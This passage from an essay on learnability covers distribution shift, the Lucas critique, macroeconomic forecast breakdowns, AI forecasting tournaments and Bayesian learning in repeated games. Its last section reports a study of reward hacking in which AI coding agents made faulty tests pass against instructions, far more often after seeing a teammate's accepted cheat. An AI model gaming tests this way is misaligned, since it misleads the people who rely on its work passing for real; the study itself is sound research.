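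If a model's excess loss in training is η, its extra error in an environment with weight w can be as large as about η/w. The ideal mixture's error grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Averaged over environments in their training proportions, the model's extra error is only about η. A model can therefore do very well on typical tests and badly in rare situations.

The error is limited if the model's use does not differ too much from its training. When no environment is more than C times as common in use as in training, the average total error is at most on the order of log C + Cη. For a C of 1,000 and an η of 0.01, both terms are about 10. Li and Teng suggest adding synthetic training data for tasks that are important but rare, which raises their weight before the model has to perform them.

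Sterkenburg is sceptical of the related claim that neural networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff's preference for simple hypotheses. In an experiment by Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025), networks with random parameters tended to produce functions that a standard compression algorithm could describe briefly. Sterkenburg accepts that this preference may help explain why networks learn well from real data. But it is a preference for one particular kind of simplicity and, like any prior, will be a poor guide to some processes.

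## Do economies repeat themselves enough to be learned?

A learner can do well in a changing world if she knows how it changes, or if she gave the true process some weight beforehand. Both are difficult in an economy, because the people in it are learning too, and they act differently when their expectations change.

The best-known example is the Phillips curve. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips used British records going back to 1861 to show that wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Other economists built similar relations into their forecasting models and advised governments on how much extra output they could gain by accepting more inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such models give no useful information about the effects of a new policy, however well they have fitted past data. Economists call this argument the Lucas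 critique.

### A slope that depends on the policy

In Lucas's example, a business sees the price of its own product but not prices elsewhere. If its price rises unexpectedly, the cause may be stronger demand for its product, which makes extra production worthwhile, or general inflation, which does not. The business can't separate the two, so it attributes a fraction φ of the surprise to its own product, where

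φ = τ²/(σ² + τ²).

Here τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level, and σ² is the variance of inflation around the rate people expect. A business raises output by β% for each percentage point that it attributes to its own product. Across the whole economy, the differences between products cancel out, which leaves

output above trend = φβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

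Suppose β is 1, τ is 2 percentage points, and the government keeps inflation at 2% on average with a standard deviation σ of 1 point. Then φ is 4/5. An analyst who plots output against inflation will find a stable line with a slope of 0.8, and with a long enough record she can estimate the slope as precisely as she likes. According to this line, inflation of 6% would raise output 3.2% above trend.

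If the government aims for 6%, output rises by 3.2% at first because nobody expects it. Once people expect 6%, output returns to trend. The table shows what happens when people understand each policy.

| Policy | Slope in new data | Output at 6% inflation, according to the old line | Actual output at 6% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation averages 2%, σ = 1 point | 0.8 | 3.2% above trend | 3.2% above trend |
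| Inflation averages 6%, σ = 1 point | 0.8 | 3.2% above trend | On trend |
| Inflation averages 6%, σ = 4 points | 0.2 | 3.2% above trend | On trend |
| The government announces each year's inflation in advance | 0 | 3.2% above trend | On trend |

In the third row, inflation is so erratic that businesses attribute most price surprises to it, and the slope falls to 0.2. In the last row, there are no surprises, so output stays on trend at any rate of inflation and the slope is zero.

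Adding past inflation to the equation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half of any rise in inflation usually carries over to the next year, and businesses know this. The analyst would find that an extra point of inflation raises output by 0.8% this year and lowers it by 0.4% next year. She would conclude that a permanent extra point raises output by 0.4% forever, but in the model it has no lasting effect.

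These errors can be large. Lucas also considers a tax credit for businesses that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming that businesses would treat any credit as permanent. But if a credit usually lasts one year and then disappears for five, businesses will hurry to invest before it ends. Lucas calculates that, with realistic interest and depreciation rates, such a credit has about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one, though he expects a smaller ratio if businesses take time to adjust.

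Lucas thought that forecasters in the 1970s made good short-term forecasts. They ignored data from before 1947 and kept adjusting their equations to fit recent errors. He compared this with a model in which the parameters follow a random walk. Someone who tracks drifting parameters can forecast the near future well, but her uncertainty grows without limit the further ahead she looks. In the earlier example of a drifting mean with q = 0.01, the variance is 0.095 for the current mean and 1.095 for the mean 100 steps ahead.

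### Looking for something that stays fixed

Lucas proposed studying how people's behaviour depends on the policy. In the example, the analyst should estimate β and τ separately and treat the slope as a function of β, τ and σ. She could then calculate the slope under a policy no government has tried. Lucas expected β to be fairly stable because it reflects technology and tastes, such as how easily businesses store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. He also saw no reason for τ to vary systematically with policy.

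Lucas acknowledged two limits to this approach. It works only if people understand the new policy, since nobody can predict how they will respond to a series of unexplained decisions. Some of the deeper parameters may also drift. He thought a random walk probably described the effect of new technology on production quite well.

The evidence that behaviour changes with policy is mixed. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith studied annual data for the United Kingdom from 1857 to 1987 and the United States from 1892 to 1987, and found large shifts in the equations for wages when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two main shifts came in 1914, when countries abandoned the gold standard, and in the late 1960s, as the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down.

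In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve changed its policy to bring inflation down. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found that the change had little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but a substantial effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Bond traders seem to have changed their expectations much faster than the people who set wages and prices. A relation can therefore remain useful for several years after a change of policy, but it can still mislead anyone who assumes it is permanent.

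Even a learner who accepts Lucas's remedy has few cases to learn from about how behaviour depends on policy. With two major shifts in 130 years, she has only three regimes to observe, so an IDM with s = 2 would give an interval 0.4 wide for the probability that the next regime has a given feature.

Many central banks now use models built from the decisions of households and businesses, as Lucas recommended, including the Bank of England, whose model is called COMPASS. The Bank's published forecasts combine COMPASS with other models and human judgement. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the past decade of these forecasts with several alternatives. Neither COMPASS alone nor a simple extrapolation from past values would have done better. This comparison does not test Lucas's main claim, which was about predicting the effects of new policies, but it is not evidence that economists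 have found parameters stable enough to make forecasting easy.

### How common are breaks?

In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, Stock and Watson (1994) looked for breaks in 76 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 1993, including output, employment, prices, interest rates and money. They tested whether each series had a stable relation to its own past, and whether that relation stayed stable when they added the past of one other series. Pairing each series with every other gives 5,700 pairs.

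One test rejected stability for more than 70% of the pairs. If every relation were stable, it should reject only 10%. Another test, for a single break at an unknown date, rejected stability for about 60% of the pairs. At the stricter 5% level, the same break test rejected stability for half of the individual series, including every inflation and interest rate series.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. The tests assume that the predictor behaves stably, so a change in the predictor can look like a change in the relation. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, simulated a stable relation in which the predictor was the actual US unemployment rate. A standard test for breaks, though not one that Stock and Watson used, wrongly rejected stability every time.

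Stock and Watson also compared sixteen forecasting methods, some of which let the parameters drift, to see whether allowing for change improves forecasts. Methods that assume fixed parameters gave the best forecasts for 57% of pairs of series, while two-series models with drifting parameters did so for only 10%. Allowing for drift makes the estimates noisier, and the added noise can outweigh the benefit even when the parameters do change. However, one of the fixed-parameter methods re-estimates the parameters every month, and this was safer than never updating them, which occasionally led to very poor forecasts.

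A forecaster may care less about whether parameters have changed than about whether she can still trust her model. Giacomini and Rossi define a forecast breakdown as a significant worsening of a model's performance on new data compared with the data used to fit it. Their test calculates a "surprise loss" for each forecast, which is its loss (such as the squared error) minus the average loss in the fitting period. For n forecasts, the test statistic is

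√n × (average surprise loss)/σ̂,

where σ̂ estimates how much the surprise losses vary, allowing for correlation between them. Suppose a model had an average squared error of 1.0 when fitted and 1.5 over the next 100 months. The average surprise loss is 0.5, and if σ̂ is 2.5, the statistic is 10 × 0.5/2.5 = 2.0. This exceeds 1.645, the threshold for a 5% test, so the model has broken down.

Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to forecasts of US inflation from a Phillips curve. Using only the figures available at the time, they found strong evidence that forecasts a year ahead had broken down, but little evidence at shorter horizons. With revised figures, they found some evidence at one month ahead but none at longer horizons. They linked the breakdowns to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates, which fits Lucas's argument. The breakdowns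 occurred while Paul Volcker chaired the Federal Reserve, from 1979 to 1987, and not under his successor, Alan Greenspan.

Rossi (2021) stresses in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that a model's parameters can change without its forecasts getting worse, and vice versa. For example, forecasts get worse if the economy becomes more volatile, even if every parameter stays the same. And if the effect of oil prices on inflation doubles while oil prices are steady, forecasts hardly get worse. Rossi's survey includes many cases where forecasting performance did change, such as the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts, which were too low for most of the 1970s and then too high for two decades.

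### Why shifts in the mean do most of the damage

Most forecasting models predict that a variable will return to its usual level after a disturbance. If that level changes, they keep predicting a return to the old one. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, call such a change a location shift and consider it the main reason for serious forecasting failures.

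Suppose inflation averages 2%, and each quarter it keeps half of its gap from 2%, plus random noise with a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows this has an average squared error of 1. Then the average rises to 6%, but she keeps using the same model. When inflation is 6%, she expects it to fall to 4% the next quarter, and her forecasts are now 2 points too low on average.

The table compares her with someone who simply repeats the latest figure, once inflation has settled into its new pattern.

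| Situation | Average squared error of the old model | Average squared error of repeating the latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average moves from 2% to 6% | 5.00 | 1.33 |
| Inflation keeps 80% of its gap from 2%, not 50% | 1.25 | 1.11 |

The change in persistence in the last row makes the forecasts only slightly worse, and the errors it causes average out to zero. After the shift in the mean, the errors are all in the same direction. Repeating the latest figure is a crude method, but it recovers from the shift within a few quarters because it does not depend on inflation having a usual level.

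Britain's official forecasters made errors of this kind after the financial crisis of 2007–09. Productivity growth slowed, but the Office for Budget Responsibility kept forecasting a return to the earlier trend. In the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, Jennifer Castle and David Hendry call the resulting chart a hedgehog because the successive forecasts stick up like spines from the flat line of actual productivity. A method that adjusts quickly to the latest data would have picked up the slowdown sooner, though not in advance, and reduced the typical error from 3.63 to 1.21 index points.

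Stock and Watson's tests found few shifts in the average, which seems to conflict with this account. They may have found few partly because they converted most series to monthly changes or growth rates. If an interest rate moves permanently from 5% to 8%, the monthly changes show one unusual month and then look as they did before. The same conversion would help a forecaster, which is why Clements and Hendry recommend methods based on changes when shifts are likely.

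### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

In May 2021, a survey asked 36 private forecasters about US inflation that year. According to the Financial Advisor's *Why Did Almost Nobody See Inflation Coming?* (2022), their median forecast for the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, which excludes food and energy, was 2.3%. As a group, they gave a 0.5% probability that it would exceed 4%, and it was on course for about 4.5%.

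British inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above what the Bank of England had forecast in mid-2021. The Bank's staff estimate that later rises in energy prices, many of them caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine, account for about half of the error, and that other global factors, such as disrupted supply chains, account for most of the rest. The staff have more difficulty explaining why inflation then stayed high. The Bank's forecasts of inflation and wage growth beyond the next few quarters were repeatedly too low after 2022, and its staff think businesses and workers may have changed how they set prices and wages.

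The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), compared the Bank with six other central banks and found that their forecasts had worsened by a similar amount. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) likewise finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks. Bernanke concluded that large errors were probably inevitable, but criticised the Bank's habit of slightly adjusting its last forecast to make each new one, which can make it slower to recognise a structural change. He also recommended replacing or thoroughly revising COMPASS, and not assuming that people's long-term expectations of inflation always stay close to the target.

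*An update on the accuracy of recent Eurosystem/ECB staff projections* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2024) found large errors in euro area forecasts from mid-2021 until early 2023, even for the next quarter. Wrong assumptions about oil prices typically explained about 90% of the error in forecasts of energy inflation before the pandemic, but only about 40% from 2020 to 2023. Even with correct oil and gas prices, the models would have predicted too little energy inflation in 2022 and far too much in early 2023. So the relation between wholesale and consumer prices, which the models treated as known, had also changed. By the end of 2023, accuracy had largely returned to its level before the pandemic.

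Chahad and colleagues also found that different institutions made errors of similar size in the same direction. Forecasters who share data and models tend to agree, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. Likewise, a comparison with benchmarks can show that the Bank of England did about as well as anyone could with the usual methods, but not that its probabilities were close to the true ones.

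A learner who had allowed for a new inflation regime would have recognised it quickly. Suppose that in May 2021 she gave it a probability of 5%, and thought inflation would exceed 4% with probability 0.5 in that regime and 0.005 otherwise. By the end of the year, her probability for the new regime would have been 0.84. But she would still have known very little about how long the regime would last.

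### What stays regular

Economies do have regular features. Stock and Watson found no convincing sign of instability in business failures, government finance and several series on orders and inventories, though their tests can miss a break. Short-term forecasts are usually reasonable in normal times, and ordinary recessions have enough in common for Hamilton's model to identify them from growth figures alone. In financial markets, returns are hard to predict, but their volatility is more predictable, and Rossi notes that financial models routinely allow it to vary over time.

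Some economic relations hold only until someone intervenes. A large fall in output usually raises unemployment, and Castle and Hendry's model of the British economy predicted a large rise in 2020. The government's furlough scheme then paid businesses to keep their staff, and unemployment rose much less. Once Castle and Hendry could estimate the scheme's effect, they added it to the model and the forecasts were close again. They also used the original forecast to estimate how many jobs the scheme had saved. A relation can therefore help estimate what would have happened without a policy, even when it no longer forecasts well.

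Good policy can also hide a regularity. Suppose a central bank foresees that a boom would add one point to inflation, and raises interest rates just enough to prevent the increase. If it does this in every boom, inflation stays at 2% and the data show no connection between booms and inflation. A learner who looked only at the data would conclude that booms do not cause inflation, but if the bank acted on that conclusion and stopped raising rates, the connection would return. Rossi discusses this problem, which Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro analysed in 2019.

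### Are economies non-ergodic?

The American economist Paul Davidson, a follower of John Maynard Keynes, argued from the early 1980s that economies are non-ergodic. He meant that past averages are not reliable estimates of future probabilities, however long the record. On this view, more data will not help someone deciding whether to build a factory that will operate for thirty years. Davidson emphasised decisions, such as building the first railway in a region, that change circumstances so much that nobody can repeat them under the same conditions.

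Davidson used "non-ergodic" broadly, to include processes whose laws change. In the strict sense, a stationary process can be non-ergodic and still be learnable, like the weather in the town with one of two climates. Davidson's argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that economies are not stationary.

No finite record can prove that claim. Hamilton's model of recessions and the river with very long dry spells are both stationary, though a short record of either can look like a permanent change. The shifts of 1914, the late 1960s and 2021 might also come from a stationary process with regimes that last for decades. This possibility does not help a forecaster much, because she would see only a few such regimes in her lifetime, and knowing that they eventually repeat would give her no more information about the next one.

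In *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, Hendry (2017) reaches a conclusion similar to Davidson's by considering shifts in the mean. In a stationary setting, the expected value of a variable, given what we know today, is an unbiased forecast with the smallest possible average squared error. Hendry argues that this result does not apply to real economies, because the mean of today's distribution need not be a good forecast of an outcome drawn from tomorrow's. If average inflation is about to rise from 2% to 6%, a forecast of 2% based on today's distribution will be too low on average.

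A Bayesian's expectations can allow for shifts in the economy and remain consistent with each other whatever happens. But the theorems are useful to her only if her probabilities for those shifts are roughly right, and she has few past shifts to estimate them from.

Both arguments are strongest for distant and unusual events. They do not explain why forecasts of next quarter's inflation are usually fairly good, or why accuracy recovered in 2023. Short-term forecasts can be accurate as long as most quarters resemble the ones just before them.

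### What do AI forecasters change?

AI systems can now forecast about as well as skilled people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares the two in FutureEval, using questions about events such as company results and political decisions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but was 20 points a year before that.

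ForecastBench, another comparison, includes "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI models had probably caught up with them. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and the entrants can see the market's price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants did worse on these questions than they would have by copying the price, and that none demonstrably did better. An AI system can therefore match excellent human forecasters partly by making good use of what other people already know.

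Tests on past data can suffer from leakage, which happens when a model's training text already contains the answer. Text from 2023, for example, probably describes the inflation of 2022, so a language model trained on it may "forecast" that inflation correctly only by reproducing the reported outcome. Live questions prevent leakage because their outcomes are still in the future. But a four-month tournament can test forecasters only on the breaks that happen in those months, and there may be none.

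Even a large improvement in scores would not show that an AI system's credences must converge to the true probabilities. If two forecasters tie, they are about equally accurate, but both could be far from the truth. Average scores also reveal little about how well a forecaster handles rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 0.5% to a surge in inflation that then happens, and another gives it 10%. The second scores 3.0 points higher on that question under the logarithmic rule, but averaged over 300 questions the advantage is only 0.01 points. If the first is slightly better on ordinary questions, the two can tie even though the second was much better prepared for the surge.

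Forecasters can also improve without learning a stable law. An AI system that reads thousands of news reports a day may notice a rise in gas prices before anyone else. This gives it better information about the current economy, but only until that information goes out of date, which happens soon. To test for convergence, researchers would need to follow an AI system's credences on the same kind of question over a long time and check whether they settled near the observed frequencies. FutureEval does not do this, and *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* confirms that entrants do not have to update their forecasts as news arrives.

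Lucas's argument also applies to AI forecasters, which learn from records of an economy where people set prices and wages, often slowly. If businesses let AI systems make these decisions, expectations might adjust to a new policy in days, and a relation that once survived for three years after a policy change could disappear almost at once. The old records would then be a poor guide to the new economy, and studying them more carefully would not be enough to correct for this.

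## Do rival agents behave regularly enough to be learned?

A single forecaster hardly affects an economy, but a rival in a game reacts to her directly and may also be trying to predict her. The simplest way to predict a rival is to treat his moves like tosses of a coin of unknown bias.

### Two players who treat each other as coins

Mia and Dan play matching pennies. In each round, they simultaneously show heads or tails. Mia wins £1 from Dan if the coins match, and Dan wins £1 from her if they differ. In fictitious play, a rule from 1951, each player uses the frequencies of the other's past moves as a forecast and makes the move that does best against it. Nachbar (1997) studied Bayesian players of such games in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. In a 1996 draft, Nachbar notes that a Bayesian would follow fictitious play if she cared only about the present round and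 believed her rival had a fixed chance of showing heads, with a beta prior over that chance. Such a player's beliefs about her rival's moves are therefore exchangeable.

To prevent ties, let Mia start with 1.5 imaginary heads and one imaginary tail from Dan, and let Dan start with one imaginary head and 1.5 imaginary tails from Mia.

| Round | Mia's probability that Dan shows heads | Mia shows | Dan's probability that Mia shows heads | Dan shows | Winner |
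|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | heads | 0.400 | heads | Mia |
| 2 | 0.714 | heads | 0.571 | tails | Dan |
| 3 | 0.556 | heads | 0.667 | tails | Dan |
| 4 | 0.455 | tails | 0.727 | tails | Mia |
| 5 | 0.385 | tails | 0.615 | tails | Mia |
| 6 | 0.333 | tails | 0.533 | tails | Mia |
| 7 | 0.294 | tails | 0.471 | heads | Dan |

Mia wins one round, Dan the next two and Mia the next three, with each winning streak one round longer than the last. After 100 streaks, or 5,050 rounds, both forecasts are within about 0.01 of 0.5. An IDM with s = 2 would give Mia an interval only 0.0004 wide for Dan's next move.

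Yet neither player ever moves at random. Someone who knew both rules would predict every move with certainty, so Mia's and Dan's predictions are each off by about 0.5 in every round. Even an onlooker who expected each player to repeat their last move would be wrong only about 50 times per player in the 5,050 rounds.

The frequencies approach those of the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can expect to gain by changing only her own. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability.

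Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that in other games the frequencies may never settle. In one version of his game, each player picks red, green or blue. Mia wins £1 if the colours match. Dan wins £1 if his colour comes just after hers in the order red, green, blue, red. Otherwise neither wins. Suppose both start with red, have no imaginary observations and keep their current colour when another looks equally good.

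| Rounds | Mia picks | Dan picks | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | red | 1 |
| 2–3 | red | green | 2 |
| 4–7 | green | green | 4 |
| 8–14 | green | blue | 7 |
| 15–26 | blue | blue | 12 |
| 27–45 | blue | red | 19 |
| 46–74 | red | red | 29 |
| 75–118 | red | green | 44 |

In the long run, each spell is about 1.47 times as long as the one before (the exact ratio solves x³ = x² + 1). The share of rounds in which Mia has picked red keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%, and so do the shares of the other colours. Nachbar finds it disturbing that the players fail to detect such cycles when an outside analyst can easily see them. The players can't detect them because each is certain that the order of the other's moves carries no information.

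That belief treats the rival as someone who draws his moves from a fixed law, which is false whenever he is learning too.

### Beliefs about strategies

Mia can instead have beliefs about Dan's strategy, a complete plan that gives his next move, or the probability of each move, after every possible record of play. She can then allow for Dan learning as he plays, because a strategy can include a rule for learning.

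Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesian players learn to predict the path of play if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually used. It is enough for each player's prior to give the others' actual strategies some positive weight, which game theorists call a grain of truth. This is the realizability condition again, and the players' forecasts merge with the truth for the same reason as before. For example, if Mia gives Dan's actual strategy a weight of one in a thousand, her expected total squared error is at most 3.5 however long they play, even if Dan's moves are neither exchangeable nor stationary.

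The theorem assumes that each player knows her own payoffs and sees every move. If the players also choose best replies to their beliefs, play eventually resembles a Nash equilibrium. They don't have to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and will defect from then on. The best reply is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. This is one of the strategies the other player considers possible, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of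 truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever, and each learns to predict the other.

The example fails if the players also consider "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, because the best reply is then no longer one of the strategies on the list.

Even when the theorem applies, players learn only what happens along the path they follow. Mia may cooperate forever because she thinks Dan would punish a single defection, in which case she will never find out whether he would.

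### Strangers from a steady population

Mia's task is easier if she plays a new stranger each time. Suppose a club has a million members who each repeat the cycle heads, heads, tails, but are at different points in it. A single member's moves are not exchangeable, because two heads in a row guarantee a tail. But if two thirds of the members are about to show heads, and Mia plays 100 of them once each in random order, the moves she sees are like draws from an urn.

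Those moves are exchangeable for Mia even if she knows nothing about the cycle. By Diaconis and Freedman's bound, treating them as tosses of a coin of unknown bias, with a suitable prior, changes the probability of any event by at most 0.0002. The assumption behind fictitious play is therefore almost exactly right here, and her forecast will probably end up near 2/3. But she learns about the club as a whole, so her forecast would be a poor guide to a long series of games against one member.

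The result holds only if her earlier games do not affect how each stranger plays. It fails if members of the population warn each other about her or read a shared record of past play. The population must also stay the same. If its members all learn from similar experience, the proportion who show heads will drift, much as businesses in Lucas's example changed their behaviour when inflation policy changed.

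### Why a grain of truth is hard to find

Whether players can learn to predict a single rival depends on whether their priors can reasonably contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give the rival's actual strategy positive probability. No prior can cover every strategy, just as no method can forecast every sequence, but Mia could still hope to cover every strategy that Dan might sensibly use.

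Nachbar's 1996 draft shows what can go wrong. Suppose Mia and Dan each think the other either always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses a fair coin, and give each possibility some weight. Both show heads in the first round. Mia now thinks Dan either always shows heads or tosses a coin, so she plans to keep showing heads. Dan draws the same conclusion about her, so he switches to tails.

From the second round on, Mia shows heads, Dan shows tails and Dan wins every time. Once Dan has shown both sides, Mia is certain that he is tossing a fair coin. Both moves then seem equally good to her, so she has no reason to stop showing heads. She gives tails a probability of 0.5 forever, although Dan is certain to show it. Neither player's real strategy was among the three that the other considered possible.

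A longer list would not help, because the best reply to a richer set of possibilities is usually more complicated than anything in the set. For matching pennies, the proof starts from any strategy of Mia's that involves no randomness. Dan has a strategy that beats it in every round. If Mia's strategy is a best reply to her beliefs, she must be practically certain that Dan will not use this winning strategy, since otherwise she could do better by tossing a coin. She therefore can't learn to predict Dan if he does use it. But his strategy is only a mirror image of one like hers, so it would be odd for her to rule it out.

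Nachbar calls a set of strategies neutral if, roughly, it treats the players and their moves alike, does not depend on the payoffs and includes simple variations on its members. In many repeated games, if players choose best replies to beliefs that satisfy neutrality, each will use a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. For some games, the proof also requires the players to be impatient. Nachbar generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003).

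The theorem shows that caution and an open mind do not guarantee that players will predict each other successfully. Players also need beliefs that already fit together to some extent before the game begins. The theorem does not imply that players must fail to predict each other, or even that they probably will.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's learning requirement is too strong, because players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies, not every strategy in the set. Under the weaker requirement, players can learn to play an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where both players gain by making matching choices. This is plausible because a player in a coordination game has no reason to avoid being predictable.

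### Rivals with unknown tastes

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a stronger negative result about games like matching pennies. They add a small random amount to each payoff once, before play begins. Every player knows the distribution of these amounts but sees only those added to her own payoffs.

Suppose Mia and Dan both predict well and care only about the present round. If Mia were certain to show heads, Dan would foresee it and show tails, but then Mia would foresee that and show tails too. So at least one of them must choose at random. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both moves are worth the same to her.

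Suppose Mia gains 1.04 if both coins show heads, gains 0.97 if both show tails, and loses 1 if they differ. She is indifferent only if her probability that Dan shows heads is 197/401, or about 0.4913. Her forecast depends on her initial beliefs and the record of play. There are only countably many possible records, so her initial beliefs can lead to only countably many forecasts. If her payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that makes her indifferent will almost certainly not equal any of those forecasts. So she never randomises, and by the same argument neither does Dan.

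The full theorem also covers players who care about future rounds, though its proof is much longer. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other. Foster and Young define learning by the average squared error over time and conclude that the predictions are substantially wrong for a positive fraction of the time, so even weak merging fails. The result holds for any learning rule based on observed moves, including one that starts with the correct distribution of payoffs and updates perfectly.

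Onlookers may find it easier to learn the players' behaviour than the players do. Foster and Young point out that the players' average behaviour can look regular to an observer, as it does in fictitious play, even though the players can't predict each other. But a forecast can change the outcome it describes, as when a rival reads a forecast of his next move and does something else.

The proof depends on perfect rationality. A player who accepts a nearly best reply can randomise without being exactly indifferent between moves. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players of this kind, who frequently test their hypotheses about their rivals against recent moves and replace those that fail. People and AI systems are not perfectly rational either, so the theorem does not show that they are unpredictable.

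### A shared oracle

Mia's prediction of Dan depends on his prediction of her, which depends on her prediction of him, and so on without end. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein still found a large set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about which strategies in the set the other player will use.

They get around this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program can use it to check whether some program, possibly itself, will output a 1 with probability greater than a given number. Suppose a program checks whether it is more likely than not to output a 1, then outputs a 0 if the answer is "yes" and a 1 if it is "no". Any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle therefore answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, so the program outputs a 1 exactly half the time. The rules allow either answer when the probability is exactly one half,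 so there is no contradiction.

The set contains every strategy that a program can carry out with the oracle's help. It includes every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the whole set, so each player's beliefs can contain a grain of truth.

Leike and colleagues study agents who know neither the game nor their rivals. Even a grain of truth does not guarantee that such agents play well, because a Bayesian who wrongly thinks an action is dangerous may never try it. The researchers therefore have each agent use Thompson sampling, in which she picks a hypothesis at random according to her posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If every agent does this, the probability that any given agent's strategy is almost a best reply tends to 1.

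Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, report in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the 2016 work did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They give a solution for repeated games with known rules, where ordinary Bayesian players converge without Thompson sampling.

They also explain why the earlier impossibility theorems do not apply. Nachbar's argument works only if every random strategy in the set has a non-random counterpart in the same set, and some strategies that use the oracle have none. Foster and Young's argument requires that payoffs can take any real value in a range, but this framework allows only countably many games. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs so that two moves have exactly equal value, which lets rational players randomise.

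No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, although a program can approximate some such oracle in the same limited way that it can approximate Solomonoff's forecasts. Wyeth and colleagues see a greater problem in the assumption that all players use the same oracle. They find this assumption hard to justify, but suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* similarly objects that the method arbitrarily picks one of an enormous number of consistent sets of answers and needs every agent to pick the same one. This requirement is much like the prior agreement that Nachbar thought players would need.

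Later work applies the oracle more broadly. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents predict a whole universe that may contain both themselves and other agents using the same predictor. The oracle answers questions about that predictor. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) combines such oracles with Solomonoff's mixture.

*Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests using infra-Bayesian hypotheses instead. Mia might then learn that Dan shows heads at least 40% of the time, even if none of her hypotheses describes him completely. She wouldn't need a grain of truth in the strict sense, but her forecasts may stay as imprecise as the hypothesis.

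### AI agents alone and in groups

Separate runs of one AI model with the same instructions and settings are about as close to i.i.d. as any agent's behaviour can be. That regularity can disappear when the agents see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents from six frontier models.

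The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. They were instructed not to write code just to pass a test, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. In some experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. The table shows results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

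| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team whose record showed only honest work | 4% |
| In a team whose record showed an accepted cheat | 94% |

The first figure comes from four cheats among 60 agents. From these counts, an IDM with s = 2 would give a probability of 0.065 to 0.097 that the next agent cheats. This range is a reasonable forecast for another agent working alone but useless for one that has seen a teammate's cheat succeed.

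Being in a team did not by itself cause the difference. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team agents cheated, but Vaid traced this to the sentence about acceptance in their instructions. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

A learner could treat agents as partially exchangeable by grouping them according to what they have seen, as de Finetti grouped tosses by coin. She would then need to know which differences matter, including ones as small as the sentence about acceptance. In another experiment, where an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw the cheat still cheated.

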